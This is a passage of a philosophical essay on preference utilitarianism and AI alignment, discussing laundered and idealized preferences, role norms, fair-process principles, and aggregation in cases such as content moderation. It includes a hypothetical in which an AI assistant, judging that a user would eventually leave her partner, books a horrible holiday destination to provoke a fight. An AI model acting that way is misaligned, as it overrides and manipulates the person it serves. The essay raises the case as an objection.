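But if all the grandfather's wants count, it is unclear why satisfying them should always be good for him. Parfit imagined feeling sympathy for a seriously ill stranger and hoping that he recovers. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never hears about it. On the simplest version of the view, the stranger's recovery still makes Parfit's life go better.

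Preferences for harming other people are the most awkward to count. Suppose a television show humiliates a man, who loses 500 units of utility, while each viewer gains 1. The total favors the show if 1,000 people watch but not if only 400 do, and it is hard to see why a larger audience should make cruelty acceptable.

### Laundering and idealizing

Harsanyi, a leading defender of adding up utilities, excluded wants like the viewers' from the sum. In a 1977 essay he ruled out those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarians help others out of goodwill, and that goodwill toward a person doesn't require helping him satisfy his ill will toward someone else. Without the viewers' 1,000 units, the show is 500 units worse than no show.

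Excluding malicious wants gives the right answer, but the viewers do want to watch. If a want can be excluded because it is malicious, then getting what you want isn't good merely because you want it. Somebody also has to decide which wants are malicious. A Weber who resents the Kellers' larger herd may be envious, or he may think the winter limit is unjust, and telling which requires a view about whether the limit is unjust.

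The political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering" preferences, and looked for reasons for it that someone who respects preferences could accept. One is that people have preferences about their own preferences. If a smoker wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't, ignoring the first want respects the second. *The self-unalignment problem*, a blog post on AI alignment, argues that people's wants about their wants also conflict. The smoker, for example, may also wish he worried less about his health. Appealing to these wants may therefore only move the conflict up a level, and there may be many stable ways to settle it.

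A more ambitious repair is to count only informed, or idealized, preferences. This handles the cases of the fan's train and the antibiotics, but it has several problems of its own.

One problem with aiming at the preferences people would have after reflection is that these may have little to do with the person who asked. In an example from *The self-unalignment problem*, someone asks an AI assistant to suggest a holiday destination for her and her partner. The AI works out that after years of reflection she would decide to leave him, so it books a horrible destination to provoke a fight. The AI may be right about what she would decide, but its choice doesn't help her with the holiday she asked about.

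Another problem is that people may still enjoy others' pain, however calm and well informed they are. If enough such people on distant planets want one prisoner to suffer, the sum of idealized preferences favors hurting him, even if none of them ever finds out whether it happened. Excluding the sadists' preferences requires Harsanyi's filter again.

It is also unclear whose preferences to count. A program that only makes paper clips behaves as if it wanted paper clips. If it feels nothing, few people would give up anything important to please it. But then feelings seem to matter as well as preferences, and defenders of the theory need to explain why. It is even less clear whether to count people who don't exist yet. A possible person might want there to be more paper clips and not care whether he is ever born, so someone could satisfy him without creating him. There are endlessly many such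 possible people, and together they want every possible thing.

These objections count against treating idealized preferences as the definition of what is good. They matter little when a town is choosing between a pool and a theater, because the people are real, their wants are mostly harmless, and the town can ask them.

### Norms for the job

AI developers face this problem in practice because they have to choose what to train a system toward. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes between a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values, which can easily differ. Suppose a woman tells her assistant to order a third bottle of wine. Her intention may be to keep a party going, and her past orders suggest that she would choose a fourth bottle too. With a clear head, she would prefer to stop at two. Her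 interests include her health, and her values include being kind to her neighbors, who are trying to sleep.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think alignment research has relied too heavily on preferences. They reject the assumptions that people behave roughly as if they were maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences, and that rational people and machines maximize expected utility. They also reject the assumptions that an AI serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that an AI serving many people should satisfy their preferences added together.

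They object to the first three mainly because preferences come from something deeper. People construct preferences from their values and reasons, and sometimes the construction doesn't finish. Someone choosing between a job abroad and caring for her father may not rank either above the other. An assistant that assigned a number to each would be making up an answer. Their argument against the fourth assumption has five steps:

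1. Developers often misread what their data measure. Suppose they ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can write out copyrighted stories, and most say yes. This is evidence about enjoyment, and adding up the answers doesn't show whether the chatbot should do it.
2. Majorities can be poor judges of harm. If most judges don't notice that an image demeans a small group, a model trained on their answers won't avoid such images. It may be better to give more weight to the people whom the harm affects, or to give copyright holders a veto.
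3. A rule for combining answers is therefore a tool, and the answers are information. Developers should choose the rule that best serves their actual goal.
4. The total satisfaction of everyone's preferences is a poor candidate for that goal. Some options are incomparable even for one person, and comparing them between people is harder. It can be done in clear cases, such as one person's dislike of wearing a mask against another's severe illness. But the comparison needs a moral justification that utility theory can't supply.
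5. Even if the total made sense, an AI that tried to maximize it would face the same problem as Hayek's central planner. No company or government has an incentive to build an AI that is impartial toward everyone, and whoever controlled one could impose their own values.

The first three steps are convincing, but a utilitarian could accept them and might well find that a copyright veto produces the highest total. One of the two justifications that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest for the veto is that everyone would prefer it on reflection, which is an appeal to idealized preferences. The fifth step shows that an AI shouldn't try to maximize the total directly, but not that the total is the wrong standard for judging results. The third step depends on this same difference between a procedure and a standard. So the case against the total as a standard depends on the fourth step, and therefore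 on whether anyone can compare a Keller's utility with a Weber's.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system follow norms suited to its role instead of aiming at preferences. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A good assistant should admit when it is unsure what its user wants, help her understand hard choices, and then leave those choices to her. It should respect the values behind her requests and refuse to harm other people for her. They think current training already works somewhat like this, because judges usually decide whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

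The people with a stake in a system would negotiate its norms. Where they can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms they would have agreed to, or letting each person run a separate system if it has little effect on anyone else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect disagreement to be most dangerous when the effects on others are large, but hope people could still agree on minimum safety standards. They are optimistic mainly because agreeing on norms should be easier than agreeing on one scale for ranking every outcome.

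### Principles from a fair process

Gabriel's 2020 article argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to find the true moral principles. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), a talk based on joint work with Geoffrey Keeling, he builds on this to propose that developers should align AI with principles that come out of a fair process.

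Gabriel and Keeling argue that two common targets for AI, human intentions and the formula "helpful, honest and harmless", give too little guidance when a system deals with several people at once. Suppose a clinic uses a chatbot to schedule appointments. Helping the patient who is typing may mean moving her ahead of someone sicker. Both targets also leave out the need to justify the system's actions to the people it affects. If patients and staff had agreed that the most urgent cases go first, the clinic could justify the wait to her, even if she would have preferred another rule.

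She might reasonably ask how fair the process was. Li points out that taking part burdens the groups concerned, and that the results may depend on whether they have the organizations to do it well. A patients' association with a paid secretary will probably have more influence than people who work night shifts.

### Aspirations instead of preferences

In *Position*, a workshop paper from June, Kazeev and Phan (2026) worry more about what happens if AI represents people's values well than about the poor representation that concerns Zhi-Xuan and colleagues.

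Kazeev and Phan give the example of *wasta*, the use of personal connections to get jobs and services. In surveys in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, roughly nine in ten people reported that getting a job this way was common. Using a cousin's contacts is sensible for each applicant when everyone else does the same. An assistant that helps every applicant do it better gives each of them what they ask for but makes fair hiring even less likely. If most applicants would prefer fair hiring, they are in a collective trap that the assistant's help makes worse. Kazeev and Phan add that the problem isn't confined to poorer countries, since 53 percent of Europeans agreed that political connections are the only way to succeed in business.

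One proposal is that developers should train AI toward what people aspire to. The goal would be competence, which means solving the user's problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. An assistant could write a persuasive sales pitch but couldn't invent a customer's testimonial. It also couldn't tell a patient that a treatment works better than it does, even if the lie would get him to take his pills. Within these limits, an AI could adapt to local customs and to reasonable differences in values, such as how much grown children owe their parents.

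The argument is strongest for accuracy. Whether a vaccine works doesn't depend on how many people think it does, and people who click on flattering answers often say they want true ones. Kazeev and Phan use this argument to answer the objection that their floor is just Western culture. They accept that the floor comes from a tradition, but argue that each part of it has a benchmark that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

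However, the floor doesn't clearly rule out everything Kazeev and Phan want it to. They list separating castes in marriage among the majority values that should worry developers. Yet a matchmaking assistant could help a family reject every suitor from a lower caste while being accurate, honest, competent by the family's own standard, and within the law. Kazeev and Phan say that safety limits on lawful but harmful answers would remain. Those limits would then have to rule out this kind of help, and they need a justification that the floor doesn't provide.

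### The choice of a standard is also a choice

All three proposals leave somebody with a decision to make. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's judgements can't replace moral reasoning and only moves the moral choices elsewhere, often out of sight. Someone still has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and which rule combines them. They regard principles from a fair process as an indirect form of social choice, so on their account Gabriel and Keeling's proposal has the same problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal requires someone to determine who has a stake in a system, and Kazeev and Phan's requires someone to set the floor and revise it.

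The same problem returns if the three village families try to agree on an order of voting instead of a pasture rule. The rule left out of the first vote always wins, so each family can see which rule each order leads to. They will rank the three orders exactly as they ranked the three rules, and their majority preferences will form the same cycle.

This doesn't favor going back to preferences, because adding them up requires the same decisions. Seth Baum (not Kevin Baum, Slavkovik's co-author) argues more broadly in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that designers have to make these decisions at the start and can't leave them to the AI. Approaches to ethics that don't combine people's views face similar questions, such as whether to count future generations or the AI itself.

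The usual reply is that people can agree on rules while disagreeing about ends. Hayek's traders needed rules about property and contracts, but no common view on whether soup matters more than music. The village families could also agree on a rule if they had to choose an order of voting for their next 50 disputes and nobody knew who would gain from which order. They could all accept drawing lots each time. The circle came back only because the families could foresee the result.

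This seems right but incomplete. Agreement is easiest when people settle the rule before the dispute, when the rule covers many cases, and when everyone would do badly without one. It is much harder for a group that can predict it will usually lose, such as the Webers, who know that their meadows will be small next year as well.

### Two users and one photograph

People who all accept a rule still have to apply it to particular cases. Baum and Slavkovik discuss an AI moderator that must decide whether to keep or remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", a photograph of a naked child in the Vietnam War. Facebook removed the picture in 2016 and restored it after protests.

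Suppose Hanna, a history teacher, has posted the photograph, and Omar, whose daughter uses the same platform, wants it removed. They care about different things, but both accept the rules that the platform should protect children, preserve historically important material, and leave posts alone unless there is a compelling reason to remove them. The first rule favors Omar, the second favors Hanna, and the third depends on whether Omar's reason is compelling, which is what they disagree about.

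Scoring the options doesn't settle what to do either. In Baum and Slavkovik's illustration, removing the post gets 3 "moral points" and keeping it gets 4. If any positive score makes an option permissible, the moderator may do either, though keeping the post is better, but if preserving history comes first, it must keep the post.

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites findings that in a substantial portion of the comparisons used to train AI, the stated principles conflict or don't favor either answer. It concludes that following principles always involves interpreting them, and that many of these interpretations show up only in how a model behaves once people are using it.

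Negotiated norms would help if they ranked the rules, but Hanna and Omar would disagree about the ranking. Randomly chosen users could vote on one, and the result might reasonably differ between a platform for historians and one for teenagers. Kazeev and Phan's floor doesn't seem to settle the matter, since the photograph is real and a caption can describe it honestly.

A fairly good solution in this case is for the platform to hide the picture behind a warning. Omar's daughter won't come across it by accident, and Hanna's readers can still see it with one more click. Omar and Hanna could both accept this without agreeing on whether history or protecting children matters more. So the reply about rules and ends passes the test here, but only because the platform has an option besides keeping the picture as it is or removing it. If it had only those two, either Omar or Hanna would not get what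 they want.

It could also draw lots. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on randomness in algorithms, uses Broome's theory of fairness to argue that a fair procedure respects claims in proportion to their strength. If Hanna's claim were twice as strong as Omar's, the picture might have a two in three chance of staying up. But somebody would have to decide how strong the two claims were relative to each other, which is much like deciding how many of a Weber's units equal one of a Keller's.

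The child in the photograph, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, is still alive. She may care how people use a picture of her, and she had no part in the compromise about the warning. Hanna and Omar can't settle between themselves whether she should have a say, or even a veto like the one proposed for copyright holders.

### Who may overrule whom

Defenders of preferences can point out that every alternative lets someone decide that a person shouldn't get what she wants. Suppose a friend wants to do something for your sake, and he can either send you on a luxury cruise or give the money to medical research. You ask him to choose the research because you care about it far more, but he books the cruise because it will do more for your own welfare. Even if you enjoy the cruise, you would have good reason to be annoyed.

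People with power have often been confident that they knew better. Doctors once classed homosexuality as a disorder, and opponents of women's suffrage claimed that most women didn't really want the vote. Theories about distorted wants can easily be used in the same way to dismiss what people say they want. If a woman is content to stay at home with her children, someone who has read Elster may conclude that, like the fox who decided the grapes were sour, she has only stopped wanting what she couldn't have, and nothing she says will prove otherwise. When a standard treats people's objections as further evidence that their wants are distorted, it is very hard to correct if it is wrong.

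A few companies write the norms for AI assistants that hundreds of millions of people use, so a user who dislikes those norms has fewer alternatives than a patient who finds her doctor condescending. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fear that whoever built an AI to maximize humanity's preferences would impose their own values. The same could happen with role norms or a floor, if the company that writes them also decides who counts as having a stake.

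This is a powerful argument for letting people run their own lives. The doctor should explain what antibiotics do, and the choir should let the man sing. But the argument is about who may decide, and it doesn't show that satisfying a want is always good. Someone can believe that the fan at the stadium would be better off leaving before the encore and still believe that nobody may drag her out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take a similar position when they treat preferences as evidence about what people value. That evidence can be wrong, but this isn't a reason to ignore it, and for most everyday requests there is no better evidence.

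The argument is also much weaker when people want incompatible things. Either Hanna or Omar may have to lose, and any decision about the television show overrules either the viewers or the man it humiliates. A rule against overruling anyone can't settle such conflicts. Adding up preferences can, but it overrules the side with the smaller total, and the totals depend on weights that somebody chose.

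Some of the hard cases don't require overruling anyone. If the village school starts admitting girls, those who see no point in reading can stay away, and those who attend can find out whether they want to read. Extra options can make a group worse off, as the new link did for the drivers, but one girl's lessons don't slow down anyone else's.
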